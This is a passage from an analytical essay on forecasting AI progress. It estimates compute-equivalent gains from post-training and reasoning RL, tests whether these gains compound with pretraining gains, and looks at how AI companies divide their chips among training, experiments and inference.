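where $p$ is the score, $C$ the training compute and $b$ a measure of how much a tenfold increase in compute helps. Take an invented family of models that scores 30% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 50% at 10²⁵. The left side is −0.85 for the smaller model and 0 for the larger one, so $b$ is 0.85. Now suppose that post-training lifts the larger model from 50% to 60%, where the left side is 0.41. On the old curve that takes 0.41 / 0.85 = 0.48 factors of ten, and 10^0.48 is about 3, so the compute-equivalent gain is threefold. A rise to 70% would be a tenfold gain, and a rise to 90% a gain of nearly 400-fold.

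The compute-equivalent gain depends as much on how steeply scores rise with pretraining compute as on the size of the improvement. If the smaller model had scored 40% instead of 30%, the same rise from 50% to 60% would count as a tenfold gain. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that a technique is very good, or that extra pretraining does little for the task.

### The techniques of 2022 and 2023

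Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to techniques that were current when they wrote, most of them from 2022 and 2023. They sorted these into five types:

- teaching a model to use tools
- prompting
- scaffolding
- choosing among several candidate solutions
- producing better data for fine-tuning

They ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, which often gave them only a lower bound. Google's PaLM is a typical case. With chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model worked examples so that it reasons step by step, the 62-billion-parameter version improved more on two sets of maths problems than it would have by growing to 540 billion parameters. Google had trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one used 540 / 62, or about 9, times as much compute.

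| Technique | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of pretraining | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Tools | over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10-fold |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | Scaffolding | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80-fold |
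| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | Solution choice | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200-fold |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | Data | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. Inference often cost no more than before, but sometimes cost around 100 times as much. A company that had a second model choose among 100 answers to every question would get better answers, but with the same compute it could run only a two-hundredth as many copies of its model.

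The gains in the table are for tasks on which each technique works well. Toolformer brought no significant improvement in translation, although one of its tools was a translator. InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning on human examples and preferences, produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold in following instructions but none on many other language tests. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with results from newer models, they found smaller gains. The measure can't be used when an agent can do something that a bare language model can't, because no amount of extra pretraining would match it.

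### From single gains to a yearly rate

A gain of $G$ that accumulates over $T$ years corresponds to a yearly factor of

$$g = G^{1/T}$$

but nothing in the study by Davidson and colleagues fixes $T$. If a tenfold gain is all that post-training contributed in one year, the rate is tenfold. Over two years it is 3.2-fold, and over the six years or so of Anthropic's average only 1.5-fold. To keep up threefold a year, researchers need another tenfold gain about every 25 months, or several smaller ones that add up to it.

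It is harder to estimate how far the gains from different techniques combine. If two techniques from a four-year period are each worth tenfold on their own and combine fully, the total is 100-fold, or 3.2-fold a year. If both fix the same weakness, the total is still tenfold, or 1.8-fold a year. Some techniques do combine. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth more than 67-fold in maths, and more than 2,000-fold when the model also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, which took over 64 times as much inference compute. But a model that has learned to reason step by step presumably gains less from a prompt telling it to do so.

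Eli and Joel's write-up for SaferAI, a risk-assessment organisation, is the only public attempt to turn these results into a trend. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a stolen or openly released model might become as people kept improving the systems around it. They estimated rates of improvement, which they call "very rough", but they mainly conclude that the existing data cannot support a forecast. Their top priorities for further work include experiments on how well the techniques combine. They would also rather test dangerous capabilities directly than rely on compute-equivalent gains averaged over tasks.

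### What reasoning training is worth

The most important post-training advance since late 2024 has been the reasoning model, which is trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. Then they used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o.

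On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain is about ninefold. Results from other benchmarks and pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, range from no gain to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. The reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

Ho and Berg call parts of their own method "quite suspicious". They had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Their curve for the GPT models also includes improvements in pretraining algorithms, so it overstates the effect of extra compute and probably understates the gain from reasoning. The choice of benchmarks may inflate the estimate, since most have short answers that a computer can check, and reasoning training works best on such tasks. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed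 essentially no improvement. The weak cases included guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. AI research involves a lot of code, which is easy to check, but it also requires a lot of harder-to-check judgement about which experiment to run next.

A tenfold gain spread over two years is 3.2-fold a year, which is close to Anthropic's guess. But the agreement depends on choosing two years and assuming that reasoning was the only post-training advance in that time.

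### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

Reasoning models do better partly because they write much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with its "extended thinking" switched off, and switching it on multiplies the number by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compare the two settings and find that reasoning training and longer thinking contribute about equally, so a tenfold gain would come from two 3.2-fold gains that multiply together.

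The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), objects that this overstates the gain from training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. He instead compares the two models at equal length, by drawing a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different numbers of tokens and measuring how far below it Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls. That distance is the gain from training. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more, which costs up to 30 times as much per question.

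| Benchmark | Points gained from training at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning | Equal-length part of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 1.5-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 2.4-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 1.2-fold |

The last column, which is not Ord's, is approximate because it applies the central tenfold estimate to every benchmark and assumes that points rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The same advance counts as tenfold if the model can reason at any length, but as 1.2- to 2.4-fold if reasoning length is limited. Ord's straight trend lines probably exaggerate the contrast on Mock AIME, where scores are close to the limits of the scale, but he finds that with any S-shaped curve, longer reasoning still accounts for the larger part of the gain.

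Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the extra cost doesn't last. In April 2025 the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. After allowing for its higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. This is a good reply to the worry that AI labour will stay expensive, but it gives less support to the 75-fold projection. That projection already includes falling costs in its tenfold gain in inference efficiency, so they can't be counted again as a gain from post-training.

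Another objection is that longer answers aren't necessarily wasteful if the tasks are longer too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes using the term "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending more relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, a reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar standard to data from METR, a group that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For tasks near that limit, successful attempts cost about 3% of what a human would, and the percentage has not risen from one leading model to the next. The limit has been doubling about every three months, and almost as fast when the analysis excludes attempts that cost more than 1/32 of the human price.

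These figures come mainly from successful attempts, which tend to be cheaper, and the costs are estimated from token counts and list prices. The figures don't contradict Ord's three benchmarks. The problems in MATH did not get longer from one Claude model to the next, so using 30 times as many tokens did make the same work more expensive. The METR data are the better guide to research work because they include tasks that take people hours.

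### Returns to more reinforcement learning

The first reasoning models used very little RL compute compared with pretraining, so developers could multiply it many times over at low cost. How much this can contribute to the yearly gain depends on how performance scales with RL compute.

The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They describe the share of problems a model solves after RL compute $C$ as

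$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the share before RL, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the next 50,000 hours followed the forecast closely. For their best recipe $B$ is about 2. At that value, a run reaches 90% of its possible gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times, after which more compute is nearly useless.

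But the ceiling applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. Computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, though progress was slower at first, and a larger base model had a much higher ceiling. A shortage of new problems seems to be a lesser obstacle, since *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that moderate repetition of the same problems works well. A developer who keeps changing the recipe can therefore keep making gains after each curve flattens.

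Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that locating the ceiling requires running RL long enough to approach it. Their runs, on small models that solve chess puzzles, mostly stay in the middle of the S-curve, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. They also find that the benefit of RL depends on how many attempts the model gets. RL steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt. For all but the smallest of the models they compared, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts would succeed, and more pretraining often raised that chance more than RL did. RL's compute-equivalent gain is therefore substantial when measured on first attempts but close to zero when measured over sixteen.

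The public evidence for the most advanced models is a handful of charts from OpenAI. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), uses them to compare how performance scales with inference compute and with RL compute. On a maths competition, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL compute must therefore grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Ord combines this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance as much as about 100 times more training compute, and concludes that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

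Ord's ratios can be turned into compute-equivalent gains. If inference compute grows by a factor $I$ and RL compute by a factor $R$, the gains are

$$G_{\text{inference}} = I^{2/3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\text{RL}} = R^{1/3}.$$

Using thirty times more tokens works out to a 9.7-fold gain, which happens to match the tenfold gain that Ho and Berg measured by other means. Tenfold growth in RL compute works out to a 2.2-fold gain, and a threefold gain takes 27-fold growth. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and pretraining is held constant, one year of 27-fold growth raises the total cost of training by about a quarter. A second year multiplies that total by more than six. Ord thinks xAI was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining in Grok 4, in July 2025, and that the other leading companies were not far behind, so the period when RL could grow this fast at little extra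 cost is probably over.

Epoch AI advises treating the 10,000-fold figure cautiously. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 chart, which has only a few points, and better algorithms can change the slope. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe has more than twice the slope of a widely used older one, although at much smaller scale. If the slope for RL on the most advanced models had doubled, a threefold gain would take about fivefold growth in compute instead of 27-fold. OpenAI evidently still thought the trade worthwhile in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that it used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

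### Choosing a figure for the projection

The yearly gain can also be estimated from overall progress. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models' scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Suppose that each point takes the same multiple of effective compute, and that 8 of the 15 points came entirely from the 13.5-fold yearly growth in pretraining. Then the other 7 correspond to 13.5^(7/8), or about 9.8-fold a year. This probably overestimates the gain from post-training, since it includes every other cause of the acceleration.

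| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's informal estimate, 2018–2024 | 3-fold |
| Tenfold gain from reasoning, over two years | 3.2-fold |
| The half of that gain that Ho and Berg credit to training | 1.8-fold |
| The same gain at equal length, using Ord's split | 1.1- to 1.5-fold |
| Tenfold yearly growth in RL compute, using Ord's slopes | 2.2-fold |
| Faster rise of the Capabilities Index since April 2024 | up to 9.8-fold |

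Threefold is a reasonable figure for how fast post-training improves the best model when it can think for as long as it needs. But the 75-fold projection should use the gain per unit of inference compute, for which the equal-length estimates are more appropriate. Replacing 3 with 1.1 to 1.5 would make research effort grow about 27- to 39-fold a year. That range depends on a single pair of Claude models from the first months of reasoning training, and newer models may well do better. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on two benchmarks, but part of that saving may come from other improvements, including better pretraining.

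## Testing whether the two gains multiply

Multiplying the yearly gains from pretraining and post-training is correct only if a better post-training recipe improves every base model (a pretrained model before any post-training) by the same factor. Otherwise the gains either overlap, because an estimate of one already includes part of the other, or reinforce each other.

Write $G_{\text{pre}}$ and $G_{\text{post}}$ for the yearly gains and $G$ for their combined effect. If they are independent,

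$$G = G_{\text{pre}} \times G_{\text{post}} = 13.5 \times 3 = 40.5.$$

If they overlap, let $\omega$ be the share of the post-training gain, in logarithms, that is already in the pretraining estimate. Then

$$G = G_{\text{pre}} \times G_{\text{post}}^{\,1-\omega}$$

and with $\omega$ at one half, the product is 13.5 × 1.73, or about 23-fold. Pretraining alone would then be improving only 7.8-fold a year. The same correction would cut the projected growth in AI research effort from 75-fold to 43-fold.

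If the gains are complements, part of the post-training gain exists only because base models keep improving:

$$G_{\text{post}} = a \times G_{\text{pre}}^{\,\kappa}$$

Here $a$ is the gain from a year of better recipes on an unchanged base model, and $\kappa$ measures how much the rest of the gain depends on pretraining. If half of the threefold gain (again in logarithms) depends on better base models, $a$ is 1.73 and $\kappa$ is 0.21. Scale-dependent algorithms, whose benefit grows with training compute, have the same effect within pretraining.

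| Relation | Both stages improve | Only post-training improves | Only pretraining improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.5-fold |
| Half of the post-training gain counted twice | 23-fold | 3-fold | 7.8-fold |
| Half of the post-training gain depends on better base models | 40.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 23-fold |

Independence and complementarity both give a 40.5-fold gain when both stages improve, but they give different gains once one stage stops improving. A forecaster who looks only at years when both stages improved therefore can't tell which one holds.

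### A test with four models

A direct test would take an old and a new base model and give each of them both an old and a new post-training recipe. Let $V$ be the capability of the result, on a scale where equal steps stand for equal multiples of effective compute, with the base model as the first subscript and the recipe as the second. Then calculate

$$I = (V_{\text{new,new}} - V_{\text{new,old}}) - (V_{\text{old,new}} - V_{\text{old,old}}).$$

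The test subtracts what the new post-training recipe adds to the old base model from what it adds to the new one. The difference is zero if the gains are independent, positive if they are complements, and negative if the new base model can already do some of what the recipe teaches. The test can't detect double counting, which is an error in the estimates and doesn't affect the models themselves. Finding that error requires checking how each factor was calculated.

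The choice of measurement scale can easily create a false result. On the S-shaped curve in "Estimating the yearly gain from post-training", a threefold gain raises a score of 50% to 60%, but 5% only to about 7% and 90% only to 93%. Anyone comparing percentage points would think the post-training recipe worked best on base models with middling scores, although the gain was threefold for all of them.

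Public data are available for three of the four models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares pretraining loss with scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149. GPT-4.5, which has a better base model (a loss of 0.876) but no reasoning training, scores 137.

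Reasoning training therefore added 22 points on the old base model, and the better base model added 10. If the two gains are independent, GPT-4.5's base model with o3's training would score about 159. A higher score would suggest that the gains reinforce each other, and a lower one that they overlap. GPT-5.5 is the closest available model to this combination, since its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). But its post-training is newer than o3's, so its score would reflect both the better base model and the newer post-training.

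### Progress on an unchanged base

The same figures do rule out an extreme form of complementarity, in which post-training gains stop as soon as the base model stops improving. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came out over eight months, all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. OpenAI's loss figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz credits nearly all of the company's progress in that time to post-training and reasoning. Toby Ord suspects, though, that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact.

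Those years show that post-training can advance for some time without better base models. They are weaker evidence of how long it could continue, because they included the introduction of reasoning training, which may have been unusually productive while it was new.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Vladimir Ivanov tried to separate the two gains statistically, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences in how models split text into tokens, and used a linear equation to predict the finished model's Capabilities Index score from that number and the finished model's release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall gained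 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (35% to 75%) happened without better perplexity. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code.

That share is larger than the 30% the projection implies, which is the logarithm of 3 divided by the logarithm of 40.5. If the other 6.4 points a year came from 13.5-fold growth in pretraining, the 6.9 points would correspond to roughly 17-fold growth. The interval around the 52% would allow anything from fourfold to about 2,500-fold growth, so it barely constrains the factor. The 6.9 points also include whatever the models gained by writing longer answers.

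A cruder comparison by Epoch AI gives a similar split. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on its index have risen 14 points a year, while the scores of non-reasoning models have risen 6 points a year. The 8-point difference is 57% of the total. But developers may have used their best base models to build reasoning models, in which case some of that difference comes from pretraining.

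Neither comparison tests for complementarity. Ivanov's equation sums a term for perplexity and a term for the date, so it assumes that a year of progress in post-training adds the same number of points to every base model. Including a term for the product of perplexity and date would test that assumption, although 19 models may be too few to estimate it. Ivanov doubts that the trend would hold for closed models, especially if their developers could no longer improve perplexity.

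### The same training on different base models

Researchers can run the full comparison on small models. Shen and colleagues did this with their chess models, combining different amounts of pretraining and RL in 36 ways. They fitted the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt to

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. The function $g$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in RL compute adds. If it were the same for every base model, the gains would simply add up in points.

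$g$ rose with the amount of pretraining, with a correlation of 0.84 between $g$ and the logarithm of the number of tokens. Larger models also improved slightly faster. Heavy RL did not make up for weak pretraining. The correlation between a base model's loss and its rank after RL strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute rose from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The team found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

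This looks like complementarity, but $g$ is measured in percentage points, and a weak model near the bottom of an S-curve gains few points even when RL improves it by the same factor as a stronger one. Shen and colleagues exclude the easy puzzles because strong models reach the top of the scale on them, and the weakest models may have a similar problem at the bottom. Refitting the results in log-odds, or converting them to compute-equivalent gains, would show how much of the effect remains.

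The fitted law also gives the optimal share of a budget to spend on RL, which rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Weaker base models benefit more from further pretraining, so they warrant a smaller share for RL. That pattern doesn't prove complementarity either, since diminishing returns to pretraining would also shift the budget towards RL.

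The evidence from larger models is more mixed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* applies one RL recipe to two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. The same equation fits both, and its estimate of how efficiently models learn from RL levels off as they get bigger. The choice of base model still mattered, since the largest Qwen model reached about 59% on held-out problems and the largest Llama model about 50%. If the levelling off continues at the frontier, the two gains may be close to independent there, but this is a considerable extrapolation from models with at most 72 billion parameters.

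*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies RL to early checkpoints to compare different stages of pretraining. Checkpoints that could solve more problems before RL, when given several attempts, generally solved more after it.

### Adding abilities or drawing them out

These results leave open whether RL teaches a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the base model limits what post-training can achieve.

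Researchers usually test this with pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, in one case by almost 30%, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

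Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that the models could solve. The base model found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. They conclude that current RL methods stay within the limits of the base model, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher can take a model beyond them.

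They also find that the RL-trained models' success rate on the first attempt remained well below the base model's success rate within 256 attempts, with only small differences among the RL algorithms. So even if the ceiling is real, post-training may have a lot of room to improve before reaching it. Making a rare success reliable is also valuable in research, where checking 256 proposed experiments could take more resources than doing one well.

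Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that whether RL adds abilities depends on the difficulty of the problems used in RL. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what its training data contained, and then applied RL to problems of various lengths. On familiar problems, RL improved first-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. When they applied RL to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on problems longer than any in pretraining.

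RL still needed pretraining to provide some initial exposure. In another experiment, the researchers changed the context of the problems, meaning the story around the arithmetic. RL failed when the new context made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The study thus found both overlap and complementarity, since pretraining on a task leaves less for RL to add, but a little exposure to a harder task makes RL possible.

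RL reinforces successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds receives no useful signal if the reward is all or nothing. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that started with a 0% chance of producing a target sequence made no progress under such a reward. In one experiment, partial credit raised an ordinary base model's success rate above 85%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the same explanation and argues that ordering problems from easier to harder can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

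Whether a model is fine-tuned before RL may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* finds that RL applied directly to a checkpoint expands the range of problems it can solve, while fine-tuning followed by RL mostly sharpens existing abilities. Shen and colleagues saw both effects in the same models in their chess experiments. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves. These gains and losses can offset each other, leaving pass@$k$ flat even when the model has learned new correct moves.

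The evidence therefore favours limited complementarity. RL depends on the abilities a model gains in pretraining, but it can extend them and doesn't need a new base model for every improvement. All of these experiments use models far smaller than frontier models, so we can't get a value for $\kappa$ from them.

### The dispute over harnessing

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods used to build AI are "mostly *harnessing*" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a large body of data. He therefore regards perplexity as central to understanding progress. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka similarly writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model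 apply it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a related distinction in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, or about tenfold together. He counted the remaining gains separately as "unhobbling", the removal of obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities. For example, a model that has to answer a maths problem immediately is hobbled because it can't work through the steps. Reasoning, tools and scaffolding remove such obstacles.

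Aschenbrenner counts unhobbling separately from effective compute, so he doesn't have to decide whether the two multiply. Counting it separately also makes clear why some gains may not recur, since a developer can give a model its first chance to reason only once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe post-training as eliciting capabilities from base models, but they treat it as a threefold gain every year. For that gain to recur, either developers must keep finding new obstacles to remove, or base models must keep acquiring abilities for post-training to bring out.

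In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. They think that system could then probably build more capable ones, even under a limit on perplexity. They say it is unclear how much post-training depends on better base models, and they give no calculation to support their judgement.

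This doesn't necessarily contradict Pachocki. Intelligence could come mostly from pretraining while today's products use only a small part of it. For the projection, the important disagreement is over how much more post-training can draw out. The progress from GPT-4o to o3 is evidence against an early ceiling, as is the large gap that Yue and colleagues found for small models. But neither shows that the remaining abilities include those of a superhuman researcher, such as choosing good problems or recognising an unpromising experiment early.

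Multiplying the gains, after removing any overlap, is a reasonable starting point for a year in which pretraining and post-training both continue to improve. If base models stay frozen for several years, it would be safer to let the post-training factor shrink, though the existing data don't show how quickly.

### A checklist for double counting

Anyone who multiplies the two factors should first check four places where the same improvement can enter both.

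- Data quality: developers increasingly put worked solutions and other reasoning material into pretraining, or into mid-training, a stage that continues next-token prediction on a narrower selection of data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reviews studies in which such data improved results after RL. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, with the same total compute. A forecaster has to assign this gain to one stage and measure the other without it.

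- Distillation: a small model trained on the answers of a reasoning model inherits some of its teacher's RL. If an analyst then takes the small model's low training compute as evidence of more efficient pretraining, the gain from RL enters the pretraining factor. The analyst should exclude distilled models or include the teacher's compute. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", so models of that kind allow a cleaner comparison.

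- Synthetic data: MacAskill and Moorhouse list it among the post-training improvements, but developers also use machine-written text in pretraining. A better post-trained model can write better text for the next base model, so one advance may appear as a post-training gain this year and a pretraining gain the next. Whoever makes the estimate should record which stage uses the text and which model wrote it.

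- Benchmarks that reward post-training: many tests ask for short answers in a fixed format, and a base model may fail them because it ignores the format. Yue and colleagues found that base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contained no examples, yet produced correct ones after enough attempts. A pretraining factor taken from finished models' benchmark scores, like Aaron Scher's, leaves no room for a separate factor of three. If the factor comes from perplexity, the forecaster still needs a conversion from perplexity to performance on the same tasks, because otherwise the two factors are in different units.

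## Dividing compute among training, experiments and running models

Pretraining, RL, experiments, the AI agents that do research inside a company and the models that serve its customers all use the same stock of chips. If several of these grow quickly at once in a projection, their total has to fit within what companies can buy or rent. A forecaster who counts every improvement only once can still assume more hardware than exists.

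The number of AI researchers a company can run depends heavily on how it divides its chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at the same time, each using a frontier model. Suppose a company uses 10% of those chips, puts half of them into research and development, and uses a tenth of that half to run AI researchers. It would have 150,000 to 850,000 AI researchers, or 0.5% of the total number of agents.

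### How fast total capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 12 to 16 million of these were already running in data centres.

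The 2.5-fold annual growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation matches the growth of new capacity better than the growth of total capacity. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown at that annual rate since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth in the total should gradually slow to the same rate. The total tripled in 2025, so companies added two units of capacity for every one they already had. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will add five units in 2026, taking the total from three to eight, a 2.7-fold increase. The total would then grow 2.6-fold in 2027 and very nearly 2.5-fold a year after that. This calculation ignores chips that wear out. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in additions is slowing further, but these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

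Leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the total. OpenAI, the only one to disclose the electrical capacity of its data centres over time, went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew even faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it roughly quadrupled each year. According to more recent figures from Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

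Some of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's compute tripled, they would be using about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

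### How companies divide their compute

The most detailed breakdown, by Epoch AI, covers OpenAI in 2024. It combines press reports of OpenAI's cloud computing costs with Epoch AI's estimates of what the released models cost to train.

| Use | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other R&D | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
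| Running models, mainly for customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The final training runs were the smallest item, and their growth is the first factor in the projection. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included a forecast for the last quarter, and on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. It excludes the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference.

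Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute costs when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share might be higher because a company behind the frontier can copy what already works and so should need fewer experiments. But Z.ai is behind the frontier too, and a single video model made up about 40% of MiniMax's training costs.

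These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP may differ. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Denain and Wu also assume that RL gets fewer FLOP from each chip than pretraining does, since the model spends much of its time generating answers. RL's share of a training budget is therefore larger in dollars than in FLOP.

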